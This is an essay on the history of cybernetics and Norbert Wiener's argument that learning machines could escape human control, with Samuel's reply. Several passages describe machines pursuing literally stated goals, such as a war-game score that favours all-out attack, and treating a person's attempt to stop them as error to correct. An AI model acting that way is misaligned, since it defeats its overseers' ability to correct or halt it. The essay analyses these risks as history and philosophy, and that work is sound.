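# Machine dominance over people and the posthuman in cybernetics, from Norbert Wiener onward

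## Feedback, control loops and the people inside them

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field in the 1940s, from the Greek *kubernetes*, a steersman. The collection *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* notes that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used *cybernétique* in 1834 for a future art of governing. The central idea is that a helmsman holding a course, a thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees and a nervous system guiding a hand all work the same way. Each compares a result with a goal and acts on the difference. Once people and machines appear in the same diagram, one can ask which of them steers, and Wiener asked this early. People have argued ever since about whether machines could come to direct the people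 who build them, and what would then become of the human.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

Cybernetics grew out of a gunnery problem. On 20 September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, to offer his services (Galison (1994), *The Ontology of the Enemy*). The offer led to a project to predict where an aeroplane would be by the time a shell could reach it.

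Wiener (1948) explained in *Cybernetics* that an aeroplane moves at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, so a gunner must fire ahead of the plane to hit it. Extending the plane's course in a straight line works only until the first shell bursts, after which the pilot zigzags. Prediction would be close to hopeless if he could zigzag with complete freedom, but too sharp a turn will make him black out and may break up the plane. His controls change only the acceleration, which takes time to change the velocity and more time to change the position. A frightened pilot also tends to fly as his instructors taught him. The recent past of the flight path therefore carries some information about its near future, which Wiener and his partner Julian Bigelow tried to extract.

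Their method was statistical. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview that shares its title with the earlier essay, describes a device that started each time with no data and used some tens of seconds of one plane's radar track to calculate how its pilot tended to move. Data from one pilot was of little use against another. The device also did not separate the pilot from the aircraft. If a plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, it made no difference to hitting it whether the cause was a gust, a design flaw or clumsy piloting.

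Wiener then treated the gunner in the same way. Some batteries took their aim directly from radar, but he wrote that usually a human gun-pointer was "coupled into" the system and formed an essential part of it. There is a lag between the gunner's decision and his movement, and another between his movement and the gun's. Timing the shell correctly requires knowing both lags, which look alike in the equations. Wiener thus treated gunner, gun, shell, plane and pilot as one system. He saw what this implied for the people in it, and later remarked that for the second time in his career, after his work on computing machines, he had been designing a device "to usurp a specifically human function".

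The predictor failed as a weapon. Shells took up to 20 seconds to arrive, and it could predict only about two seconds ahead. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says the project was not a success. Accounts differ on how much of the machine was built. An Open University course text says it was never fully constructed, while Galison (2018), in *How Technology Changes Our Concept of the Self*, says Wiener built it but fell short of what he needed. Yet the officials who saw it run found those two seconds uncanny, because the machine seemed to anticipate what a man was about to do. This is a small basis for a theory of human intention, which is worth remembering when reading the large claims that followed.

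### What the enemy did to the theory

In Galison's account, Wiener began by treating the German pilot as a servomechanism, a self-correcting device such as a thermostat or a homing torpedo. He then extended this view to the Allied gunner, then to the heart and people's sense of where their limbs are, then to human intention in general, and finally to nature itself. Galison finds that the cybernetic enemy "becomes the basis on which we understand ourselves", which reverses the usual assumption that we understand strangers by analogy with ourselves.

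Wiener pictured the enemy as rational, calculating and hidden, whereas Allied propaganda often pictured the Japanese as subhuman, and a bomber crew at high altitude hardly pictured the people below at all. Because nobody could question this opponent, Wiener described him entirely from outside, by what went in and what came out, as engineers do with a device they call a black box. He modelled his own gunner the same way, though he could have asked him what he was thinking. Galison takes this to be the moment when the picture of the enemy turned into a picture of everyone. He offers a parallel from the end of the war, when American analysts who had walked through Hiroshima and Nagasaki started to look at Pittsburgh as a target.

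Galison thinks this ancestry should count for a good deal. Donna Haraway, the feminist theorist of the cyborg, had welcomed cybernetics because it treats no body as having a fixed essence, which leaves less basis for racism and sexism. Galison replied that the associations with weapons and with people as black boxes "do not so simply melt away".

There are reasons to hold the thesis more loosely. Pickering points out that feedback was in use long before the war, in the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines and in household thermostats. Galison grants that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson applied the idea to social life, where there was no enemy to target. And in Wiener's own account, a medical question led from the gun to the body. He and Bigelow reasoned that if voluntary movement depends on feedback, then excessive feedback should make a patient overshoot, correct, overshoot further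 and end up swinging helplessly. They asked the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any such disorder existed. He answered at once that doctors knew it as purpose tremor and often found it with injury to the cerebellum. This successful prediction supports the theory regardless of its wartime origin, though one clinical resemblance is far from proof. The wartime origin does explain why the theory left out the inner life from the start.

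### A control loop, with numbers

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, comparing with a goal, deciding and acting. Feedback is the return of information about an action's result to whatever chooses the next action. Wiener's everyday example is picking up a pencil. Hardly anyone knows which muscles this takes, and even an anatomist could not do it by willing each contraction in turn. A person decides to pick the pencil up, and each stage of the movement then reduces what remains to be done.

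Suppose the hand starts 8 centimetres away and each cycle removes half of the error that remains. The error goes from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1, and after seven cycles it is under a millimetre. If *k* stands for the fraction of the error that each cycle corrects, the rule is

next error = (1 − *k*) × present error,

with *k* equal to one half in this case. Other values behave very differently, and so does a hand that someone jogs on the way. A minus sign below means that the hand has gone past the pencil.

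| Cycle | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.5, with a knock of 3 cm in cycle 2 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −12 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 | −27 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 40.5 |

The column with the knock shows why engineers like feedback. The rule makes no provision for knocks, but the loop corrects for this one because it acts on any error, regardless of the source. Wiener's example is the steering engine of a ship. Friction that holds the tiller back also opens the steam valves wider, so the rudder ends up near the angle the helmsman set, whatever the load.

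With *k* at 1.5, the hand overshoots every time but still settles. Above 2, each correction leaves a larger error than the one it corrects, and the swings grow without limit. Engineers call this hunting, and the tremor patient has the same trouble with a glass of water. A delay between sensing and acting can cause the same swings at much lower values of *k*. Feedback is negative when the correction works against the error. Positive feedback adds to the signal that produced it.

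People can work inside such a loop or supervise it. The gun-pointer is inside it because he performs one of its steps, and the loop breaks if he lets go. A supervisor leaves the steps to the machine and watches how well they go. Someone who sets a thermostat, notices an hour later that the room is stuffy and turns the dial down is supervising. In effect, she runs a slow loop around a fast one. She can change the goal, change the rule or switch the machine off.

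Someone who is only steered by a loop has none of these options. A warehouse packer, for example, might wear a headset that directs him to the next shelf and sets his pace by how quickly he reached the last one. The system senses what he does, compares it with a target and issues the next instruction, and nothing he says changes the target. Wiener disliked this kind of arrangement long before such headsets existed, and he did not think it required machines. In the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) protested against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he ascribed to fascists and to strong men in business and government.

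A person can be inside the loop without being in charge of it. The gun-pointer acts in every cycle, yet a working predictor would have told him where to aim. The question of machine dominance depends on effective control, the ability to change or stop a process in time to make a difference. A supervisor may have the full right to intervene and still lack effective control if her correction comes too late or if she has too few different responses for the things that can go wrong. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the second limit requisite variety.

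### How a torpedo came to have a purpose

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) drew philosophical conclusions from the gunnery work in a seven-page paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Scientists had by then largely stopped talking about purpose, because explaining an event by the end it served seemed to place the cause after the effect. The paper proposed to revive the term by looking only at what an object does to its surroundings and what those surroundings do to it.

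"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines teleological behaviour by sorting behaviour into kinds. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, as a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, a final state in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. The paper keeps the old word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that uses feedback, so that the margin of error at each moment governs what the object does next. It also ranks teleological behaviour by how far it predicts. An amoeba just follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

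By this test most machines have no purpose of their own. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement doesn't tend toward any final state. A gun fails too, since someone can fire it at random. A torpedo that homes on its target passes, because the target's position keeps correcting its course. People pass for the same reason. Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that someone lifting a glass of water chooses only the purpose, and the muscle movements follow automatically. They claimed that one method of study serves for both people and machines, and that no difference in kind had turned up so far. They accepted that the two differ in other ways, since organisms are made of proteins and machines of metal, and no machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary.

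"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour into a kind with feedback and a kind without, but then says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. A frog's strike at a fly doesn't easily fit the second claim, because it is too quick to be corrected on the way. Perhaps the signal the frog receives before it strikes is meant to be enough, since the paper says only that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", but then the line between the two kinds blurs.

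Philosophers raised a more serious objection. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the American philosopher Richard Taylor called the essay highly original but criticized its definition of purpose. Najafi and Galison recount his counterexamples from 1950. He asked whether a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve had that as its goal, whether a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by had a goal, and whether a roulette wheel acquires a purpose when somebody weights the rim. Wiener and Rosenblueth accepted that the weighted roulette wheel was purposeful, adding only that it was passive, unlike a guided missile.

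That reply concedes more than it needed to. Taylor's cases weaken the loose definition, under which a thing has a purpose if someone may interpret it as having one. They have little force against the strict definition, which requires that the error control the behaviour. If the passer-by moves one step to the left, the brick falls exactly as before, whereas the torpedo turns if the ship moves. This test doesn't require looking inside the torpedo or assuming it has feelings, and it leaves open whether purpose in this thin sense is what anyone means by human purpose. By 1950, on Galison's account, Wiener had come to think that it was, and held that intention is only self-correcting motion toward a goal. The 1943 essay doesn't establish that, and the question of machine control doesn't depend on it.

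### Machine control as a question

That question needs only the thin sense. If only people have purposes, a machine is an instrument and can no more direct its owner than a hammer can. A machine with a goal in the 1943 sense is different because it corrects for whatever pushes it off course. The figures in the table's column would be the same if the 3-centimetre knock came from a person trying to pull the hand away from the pencil. Unless the designer has given the machine some way to register that a person wants it to stop, the loop treats her interference as one more error to remove, and this requires no malice or awareness. We can then investigate who controls whom by asking which signals reach what, how soon, and who can change the goal.

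Domination by a machine can also be defined without first settling whether machines have minds or wills. A system has practical dominance over people when their lives depend on what it does and they cannot in practice correct or stop it. Both conditions are necessary. A patient's life depends on her pacemaker, but it does not dominate her, because a surgeon can reprogram it. A wind-up toy that nobody can switch off does not dominate anyone either, because no one's life depends on it. The skipper of a small boat chased by a homing torpedo meets both conditions for about a minute. Galison uses such a skipper to make the related point that if the man said the torpedo was trying to get him, Wiener would have taken the sentence as plainly true. The dispute is about whether anything like the skipper's position could last and extend to a whole society.

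The word "posthuman" has two largely unrelated meanings in this dispute. The first comes from posthumanism, a body of scholarship that rejects the liberal subject as the model of the human. The liberal subject is a self-contained individual who owns and directs himself or herself. Posthumanism is a claim about what people are, and perhaps always were, and does not by itself predict their extinction. Its sources include Wiener's merged pilot and plane, with no line between the man and the machinery. The second meaning is the successor scenario, a forecast that machines, or human minds moved into machines, will replace biological humans as the leading form of intelligence. One can accept either and reject the other. Practical dominance differs from both, since people could lose effective control of a system and humanity could still continue for centuries with its idea of itself unchanged.

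Wiener believed that machines could escape effective control without having any will. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote a program that learned to play checkers, answered that a machine has no will and carries out only the intentions people give it. The French Dominican Dominique Dubarle, writing in 1948, worried about a "machine for governing" that would administer a society, and so about the people who might rule through it. Wiener shared that worry. In 1947 he wrote that some people hoped the new science would do enough good to outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power, which he called "a very slight hope". The idea that machines will succeed humanity is older than cybernetics. The English novelist Samuel Butler raised it in the 1860s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec later welcomed the prospect. Haraway and the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, whose account of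 the posthuman is the best known, doubt that people were ever the separate controllers everyone else in the argument fears losing.

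## Wiener's argument that machines can escape effective control

Wiener thought that people could lose control of a machine even if no person or machine intended it. He never set out the whole argument in one place. Parts of it appear in a technical book, two books for general readers, an article in *Science* and a magazine interview from the year he died. Over the sixteen years these works span, he changed his mind more than once about how near the danger was.

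### How near the danger seemed

In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, in a passage later reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) imagined a fast computer as the central nervous system of an automatic factory. It would have thermometers and photoelectric cells for sense organs, motors for muscles, and gauges to report what the motors had done. He wrote that such machines turned Samuel Butler's fantasy of machine rule into "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". His explanation was economic. Machines would work as slaves do, and anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its terms. The steam shovel had already priced out the labourer with a pick, and the computer would do the same to routine brainwork, until the average person had nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. In this account, machines dominate people by undercutting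 them in the labour market, and people can still switch the machines off.

A year later, in *The Machine Age* (1949), Wiener raised the possibility that machines that learn might go against their makers' wishes. In an extract that Vice printed, he warned that each degree of independence people give such machines is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". The essay went unread for more than sixty years. According to dusan (2013), in *Norbert Wiener*, Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, asked Wiener to describe the coming machine age, disliked the draft and asked for another, which the paper never ran. The independent scholar Anders Fernstedt came across the essay in the MIT archives in December 2012.

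Five years later, in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener sounded calmer. Dubarle had imagined a machine for governing, and Wiener replied that it would not take control of humanity by itself. It was "far too crude and imperfect" to show a thousandth part of a human being's independent purpose. He instead feared the people who might use it. He argued that no machine could yet allow for the great range of things people may do, and that a machine could dominate only a society so run down that its members no longer differed from one another. He also described Butler's warnings, which he had treated as a real problem in 1948, as figures of speech.

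The historian Steve Heims, introducing a reprint of Wiener's book, regretted that the 1954 edition was less blunt than the 1950 one, and he connected this with the politics of the McCarthy years. Those politics might explain a softer tone, but they hardly explain a technical judgement about what machines could do. Wiener also qualified the reassurance with a "so far", and a few pages later he withdrew much of it, writing that a machine that learns is in no way obliged to make the decisions that people would have made or would accept. He seems to have thought such machines dangerous in principle but not yet worth fearing, since he also judged that it was too early to build even a chess player that learned.

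By the end of the decade, Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat Samuel after ten to twenty hours of practice. Wiener remarked in the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics* that the idea of a learning machine was as old as the field, because a gun predictor could work up its own statistics from the flights it had tracked, but Samuel's program was now a clear example. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that *Science* printed in May 1960, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in, from which people inferred that they could always step in and change what the machine did. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and that the catastrophe Butler had foreseen was coming "nearer and nearer".

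Wiener used the word "some" deliberately. He thought the brain would long remain better than any machine at some level of thinking, though that level might keep rising. He also allowed that people may in principle come to understand the parts of any machine they make, but this might take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, or even several generations.

In 1954 Wiener had asked whether a machine could have enough independent purpose to rule, and he answered no. His 1960 argument does not quite contradict that answer, because it no longer requires independent purpose. He now argued that a machine could escape its makers' control merely by being faster than they are and better at one thing, even if it were crude in every other respect. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, because pointing out the machine's stupidity no longer refutes it.

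Wiener overstated what the checkers program showed. He wrote that such machines definitely escape the "completely effective control" of the man who made them. Samuel could no longer foresee the program's moves and, for a while, could not beat it, but he could still switch it off whenever he liked. Completely effective control would include knowing every move in advance, but a person can be in charge without that, as clients are when they employ a good lawyer.

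In 1960 Wiener had worried that a machine could outrun people who were trying to control it, but by 1964 his emphasis had moved again, to the danger that people would stop trying. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964, he called robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike". He said machines were certainly not learning more than people did, and would not for a long time, if ever. Yet he also said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and that if people turned out to be less clever than their machines, it would be suicide, not assassination.

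### The argument in three premises

These texts contain the materials for a single argument. The numbering is not Wiener's.

1. A machine's conduct can depart from what its makers want.
2. People may be unable to correct it in time.
3. People hand decisions over to machines and do not take them back.

If all of this holds for a system on which lives depend, the result is practical dominance. The premises must all be true of the same machine at the same time. If a machine always did what its makers wanted, depending on it would be no worse than depending on the water mains. If it went wrong slowly and visibly, people would repair it. If they took the decision back after the first disaster, they would have suffered nothing more lasting than an accident. Samuel's program surprised its maker, but nobody had given it control of anything important.

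An operator needs more than an off switch to correct a machine. Wiener compared the operator with a patient who has locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand because his legs send back no signals about their position. Similarly, an operator may have a good switch within reach but learn too late that he should press it. The journalist Doug Hill writes in *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017) that Wiener treated speed as the most basic reason control fails. Speed mattered to Wiener, but the ataxia comparison suggests that the operator's problem is a lack of information, which a slow process that nobody could read would cause as well as a fast machine.

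Wiener's argument does not require a machine to be hostile or conscious. A machine departs from its makers' wishes whenever the purpose they gave it differs from the one they had in mind. People fail to correct it because they are slow or uninformed, and it is people who hand over decisions. Wiener also applied the argument to organizations. He wrote that an army, a government bureau or a corporation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is a machine too, and that it will not give the right answers to anyone who asks it the wrong questions.

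Not all of Wiener's stories help his argument. He returned several times to the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who breaks the seal on a jar and frees a jinni. During its ages in the jar, the jinni has sworn to kill whoever frees it, and the fisherman survives only by flattering it into climbing back in. Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener also used, fits much better because the danger comes from a broom following an order, without the jinni's grudge. The boy remembers the spell that makes the broom fetch water but not the one that stops it, and he is close to drowning when his master comes home.

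### Literal-mindedness

The broom also illustrates what Wiener meant by literal-mindedness, in which a machine pursues the goal people stated, even if they meant something else. He preferred to explain the idea with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major shows an English couple a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the father wishes for £200. Soon a man from their son's factory tells them that their son has died in an accident there and that the company is offering them £200. They wish him back, and that night something knocks at the door. They use the last wish to send it away.

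In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" to argue that magic gives people what they ask for, even when they should have asked for something else. The father in the story wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He never said that his son must not die for the money, because it would not have occurred to him to say so, and no human messenger would have needed to be told.

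Wiener worried most about learning machines that would decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and the Soviet Union were both toying with the idea. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, which need a rule for deciding who has won. Wiener warned in 1960 that the machine might then win "on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including national survival.

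As an invented example, suppose a machine can choose among three policies and correctly forecasts their results, which its designers score by counting destroyed cities.

| Policy | Enemy cities lost | Own cities lost | Score A: enemy losses only | Score B: enemy losses minus own | Score C: enemy losses minus twice own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out attack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Limited strike | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
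| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The machine selects the policy with the highest number in the column its designers chose. With score A, it destroys both countries and records its best possible result. It selects the limited strike with score B and refrains from attacking only with score C. The machine works correctly in all three cases. Its designers decided between war and peace when they chose the column, perhaps without noticing.

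A more capable machine would make this worse, because a good planner working with score A will find the all-out attack, while a weak one might miss it and choose something milder. Wiener made the general point in 1964, when he wrote that people had always had inadequate ideas of their own purposes, but that this did relatively little harm while they lacked the technical means to carry them out.

He also gave reasons to expect the wrong score. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so there were no experts who could check it. The errors would also tend to understate the damage. If nuclear war is self-destruction, generals and admirals lose much of their purpose, and missile companies lose a product that is ideal for them because it can be used only once. Such people have reason to like low estimates of the damage, and anyone who supplies those estimates can appear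 patriotic. Wiener offered no evidence for this, but it explains better than forgetfulness why intelligent people might give a machine a goal that leaves out something they would not want to lose.

Careless wishes seldom ruin anyone in ordinary life because people get most things in stages. A man who orders a larger kitchen sees the walls go up, and he can object if the builders start on the garden. As Wiener put it, the feedback goes through us. A machine that handles the feedback internally and shows nothing until it has finished removes this protection. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over if he saw it driving into a tree.

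In 1954 Wiener still thought that only machines that cannot learn were completely literal-minded. He sorted decision machines into a monkey's-paw type and a bottled-djinnee type. A machine of the paw type follows fixed rules, so people can protect themselves by studying the rules before they let it decide anything. A machine of the djinnee type learns, so the rules it follows in use may differ from the ones its makers examined. In the same chapter he distinguished constraints, which learning cannot alter, from preferences, which are only tendencies. If a designer leaves the rules of chess out of the constraints, a learning machine may start doing something else entirely without notice.

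By 1964 Wiener expected learning machines to be literal-minded as well as unpredictable like the djinnee. He defined a learning machine for U.S. News & World Report as one that follows a policy and examines the results from time to time, to find out whether changing some quantity in the policy would be an advantage. This kind of learning needs a standard for what counts as an advantage but doesn't change it, so the machine is literal about the goal and unpredictable about the means. The combination is worse than either fault alone, because the goal omits wishes that people never stated, and people can no longer tell from the rules beforehand which of those wishes the machine will violate. The chess-playing machine that turns to another task has a different fault, which is that its goal itself changes. Wiener said much less about that fault.

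### The slave who is too clever

The *Science* article also contains a weaker argument for the same conclusion. Wiener grants that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but argues that it is also self-contradictory. A master wants his slave to be intelligent, so as to be useful, but also subservient, and Wiener writes that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He suggests that clever Greek philosophers who belonged to duller Romans must often have directed their masters' actions. He concludes that machines similarly come closer to dominating people as they become more capable.

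If "subservience" means never disobeying an order, it does not contradict intelligence. Suppose that a household needs a hundred decisions a day. A master who dictates all hundred has no use for an intelligent slave. If he dictates only ten, the slave makes the other ninety and may still obey all ten orders. The master cannot make every decision himself and also benefit from the slave's judgement, but it does not follow that the slave's ninety decisions will go against him.

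Wiener's analogy between machines and slaves depends on the slave wanting something different from what his master wants. A real slave had every reason to want his freedom, an easier day, or some hold over the man who owned him, and he wanted these things before anyone gave him an order. His intelligence was dangerous because he could use it to pursue them. A machine starts with no such interests. It may well end up with the wrong goal, but its literal-mindedness already explains that, so the slave analogy adds nothing.

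The two arguments even imply opposite dangers. The monkey's paw is dangerous because it is too subservient and grants the father's wish exactly as he speaks it. A clever slave sent to fetch £200 would have known that his master wanted the son alive. Wiener may have noticed something like this, because the Greek philosopher has a different role when he reappears in 1964. There, gadget enthusiasts hope that machines will relieve them of hard thinking, as such a slave might have done for his master. Wiener answers that a goal-seeking machine will reliably pursue people's own goals only if they design it to do so.

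Wiener's chess example also counts against the slave argument. A machine with the rules of chess built in as constraints can become arbitrarily good at tactics without ever making an illegal move. A defender of Wiener could fairly reply that chess has few rules, and that nobody can write down all the constraints for running a factory or a war. But then the difficulty lies in writing the rules rather than in the machine's intelligence, which is the same difficulty Wiener illustrated with the monkey's paw.

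The story still gives good reason to think that people would struggle to correct a machine that reasons better than they do. A master who cannot follow his slave's reasoning cannot check it, even if the slave is devoted to him. He has no grounds for refusing the slave's advice, so the slave steers the household, whatever his own aims are. The story does not support the premise that the machine's conduct will depart from what people want.

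### Why people would hand decisions over

A machine that follows its instructions literally does little harm until somebody puts it in charge of something. In 1954 Wiener argued that Americans in particular might do this because they had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he meant a grasp of what their purposes should be. As an example of someone who finds out whether a machine works without asking what it is for, he described a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. Within a week or two, it was clear that the engineer did not care much about the music but was fascinated by the mechanism.

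In 1964 Wiener named this type the gadget worshipper and portrayed him as nastier than before. The gadget worshipper wants power, and other people exasperate him because he cannot depend on them. Wiener said such a man could be recognised by the meek subordinates he chooses, who are of little use once they stop acting on his orders. He is delighted to find that a machine can replace them, because it does the work quickly, without back talk or even a doubtful look when he does something shady. Wiener called the use of great powers for base purposes sorcery, and he meant it as a moral charge. He said he knew the type best from free enterprise, but that it also existed under communism.

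He suspected that people also want to escape responsibility for a dreadful decision, though he admitted that this motive is harder to establish in any particular case. Castaways draw lots to settle which of them the others will eat first, and whoever arms a firing squad puts some blanks among the live cartridges. In Wiener's view, Adolf Eichmann's defence rested on the same wish. A machine suits the purpose because it has an air of objectivity and the person relying on it cannot fully understand it. He had no doubt that the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war would soothe his conscience this way. He had already written in 1954 that it would not work, and that a man who throws his responsibility to the winds will find it coming back "seated on the whirlwind".

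Wiener put the matter more mildly in U.S. News & World Report, where he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" and that the word "machine" had bamboozled people about what they could safely leave to machines. He estimated, without giving a source, that people were using computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases, and said that many were trying to buy intelligence they did not have. Asked about automation, he said that people certainly used it unintelligently too, but that examples were not his field.

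These character sketches give reasons for handing a decision over, but the premise also requires an explanation of why people would fail to take it back once the results turned bad. Wiener's economic argument of 1948 offers a better explanation. Even an energetic and responsible employer who goes back to human judgement is at a disadvantage against competitors who have not. Wiener saw that competition would drive down the price of routine human decisions, but he did not conclude that it might also keep people from reclaiming the important ones. In the 1964 interview he compared the knowledge of how to build computers to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate, because neither could be undone. But he still thought that people could choose not to use a particular machine, since they had held back from new inventions before.

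### What he proposed to do

Wiener's remedies are weak compared with his diagnosis. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which he refused to send one of his wartime papers to a researcher working on guided missiles. He conceded that the man could obtain it elsewhere with enough effort, so the refusal was little more than a protest. In *Cybernetics*, which he was writing that year, Wiener rejected suppression because he thought it would leave the field to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He wanted scientists to keep to subjects far from war and exploitation, such as physiology, and to make sure that a large public understood what was happening.

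Wiener also went to the trade unions. One or two people high up in the CIO, an American union federation, gave him an intelligent hearing, but he found that union officials knew wages and shop-floor disputes well and were unprepared for questions about whether labour had a future. His answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling. He wrote that reaching it would take a good deal of planning and struggle, but he did not say what people should plan. Technology and Society repeats Heims's account that when he asked mathematicians and scientists about Wiener's social concerns, they typically called Wiener a great mathematician and an eccentric, and said they could not take him seriously on the subject of society.

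In his 1960 article, Wiener advised that before people start a machine they cannot interrupt, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. This advice is sound, but it restates the problem, because people can be quite sure of a purpose and still be wrong, as the father with the monkey's paw was. Wiener gave no method for checking whether a purpose is the right one. He closed the article by asking people to use their full imagination to examine where new powers may lead, and not to assume that faster progress is always better.

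Wiener came closest to a design in *God and Golem*, where he outlined a scheme for machine translation. A machine that learns to translate needs a standard of good translation, and Wiener did not believe that linguists could write one down as a complete set of rules. As a partial test, one machine could translate an English text into Danish and another could translate it back, but someone who knows English would still have to judge whether the two English texts matched. He therefore proposed a mixed system with an expert human translator as its critic. The critic would teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher does, and could choose among several versions of each sentence instead of waiting for a finished text. Similarly, a machine used in medicine might pick out what was relevant to a diagnosis and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. People would have to keep revisiting such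 arrangements as circumstances changed.

This scheme addresses literal-mindedness directly, because the critic can reject a result for reasons that nobody thought to write down. But it works for translation only because a competent person can read the result before anyone acts on it. Wiener saw that the scheme did not carry over to atomic war, the case he feared most, and he ended the discussion by reminding readers that such a war has no experts. He thought fail-safe devices, which were then in fashion, were useful only against dangers that somebody had already recognised.

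Wiener was also vague about how long the human critic would stay. He wrote that the machine might eventually absorb enough instruction to work without human participation, apart from an occasional refresher course. The translation office would still need an expert linguist. Even so, he was describing people giving up a check they had good reason to keep, and he presented this as the machine reaching maturity.

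Wiener's most concrete proposal about the bomb, made in one sentence of his interview with U.S. News & World Report, was to have machines work out what would happen if someone pushed the button in many different circumstances. The machines would then tell people when not to push it, whereas other people wanted machines to tell them when to push it. His proposal would leave the decision with a person, at least formally. But somebody would still have to define in advance, in terms a machine can score, when a nuclear war is not worth fighting.

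## The objection that machines have no will of their own

Arthur Samuel published a reply to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article, and called it a refutation. Wiener's article had carried a warning under its title that learning machines might develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Its main example was Samuel's own checkers program, and Samuel did not think the program had baffled him.

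### What goes in and what comes out

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage. Samuel denies that a machine is a genie, works by magic or has a will. Apart from the occasional breakdown, he writes, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The intentions a machine may seem to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by following rules the programmer also supplied. Samuel adds that the machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Anyone who disagrees, he concludes, must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines do.

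Samuel's argument is better than the slogan that computers only do what people tell them, because the subsidiary intentions allow it to account for a learning program that surprises its author, which seems to refute the slogan. Gilbert Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel expected programs that would change their own rules, change the way they changed them, and even design and build more powerful machines. Samuel insisted that none of this would give a machine a will, since people would first have to show it how to proceed. On this view, nothing a machine does can prove that it has a will.

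Samuel's view also leaves people responsible for what machines do. In comments he drafted two decades later, Samuel (1981) complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener would have had little reason to object, since he feared officials who would use a machine's decision to avoid responsibility.

A programmer can "put in" rules without knowing everything that follows from them. Burck gives the number of possible choices in a game of checkers as 10<sup>40</sup>. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need more than twenty trillion times the age of the universe to finish. The rules fit on a page and settle which moves are best in every position, but someone can give them to a machine without knowing what those moves are. Samuel is right that the program's play follows from what he gave it, but this would reassure a programmer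 only if he also knew what followed.

Samuel's choice between magic and illusion therefore does not apply to Wiener, who had not claimed that machines have wills independent of their programming. A machine's move can be surprising without magic if it follows from the rules by a calculation too long for anyone to do. Not everyone found illusion, the other option, absurd. Burck describes the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon arguing that people are no more or less determinate than computers, because genes program them at birth and experience programs them afterward.

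The definition of "machine" doesn't help Samuel much either. The philosophical essay *Can Machines Think?* cites an Oxford English Dictionary sense of the word that contrasts a machine with a being that has "life, consciousness and will". If the word already excludes a will, then machines have none by definition, but we can't infer from this what a particular machine will do.

### Samuel's exception

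Samuel admitted one apparent exception in 1964. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He guessed this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck cites an estimate from others that copying the brain would cost more than a billion billion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That total is far too high for those prices. Burck gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion, and even 10,000 connections per cell would bring the total to only about $1 trillion.

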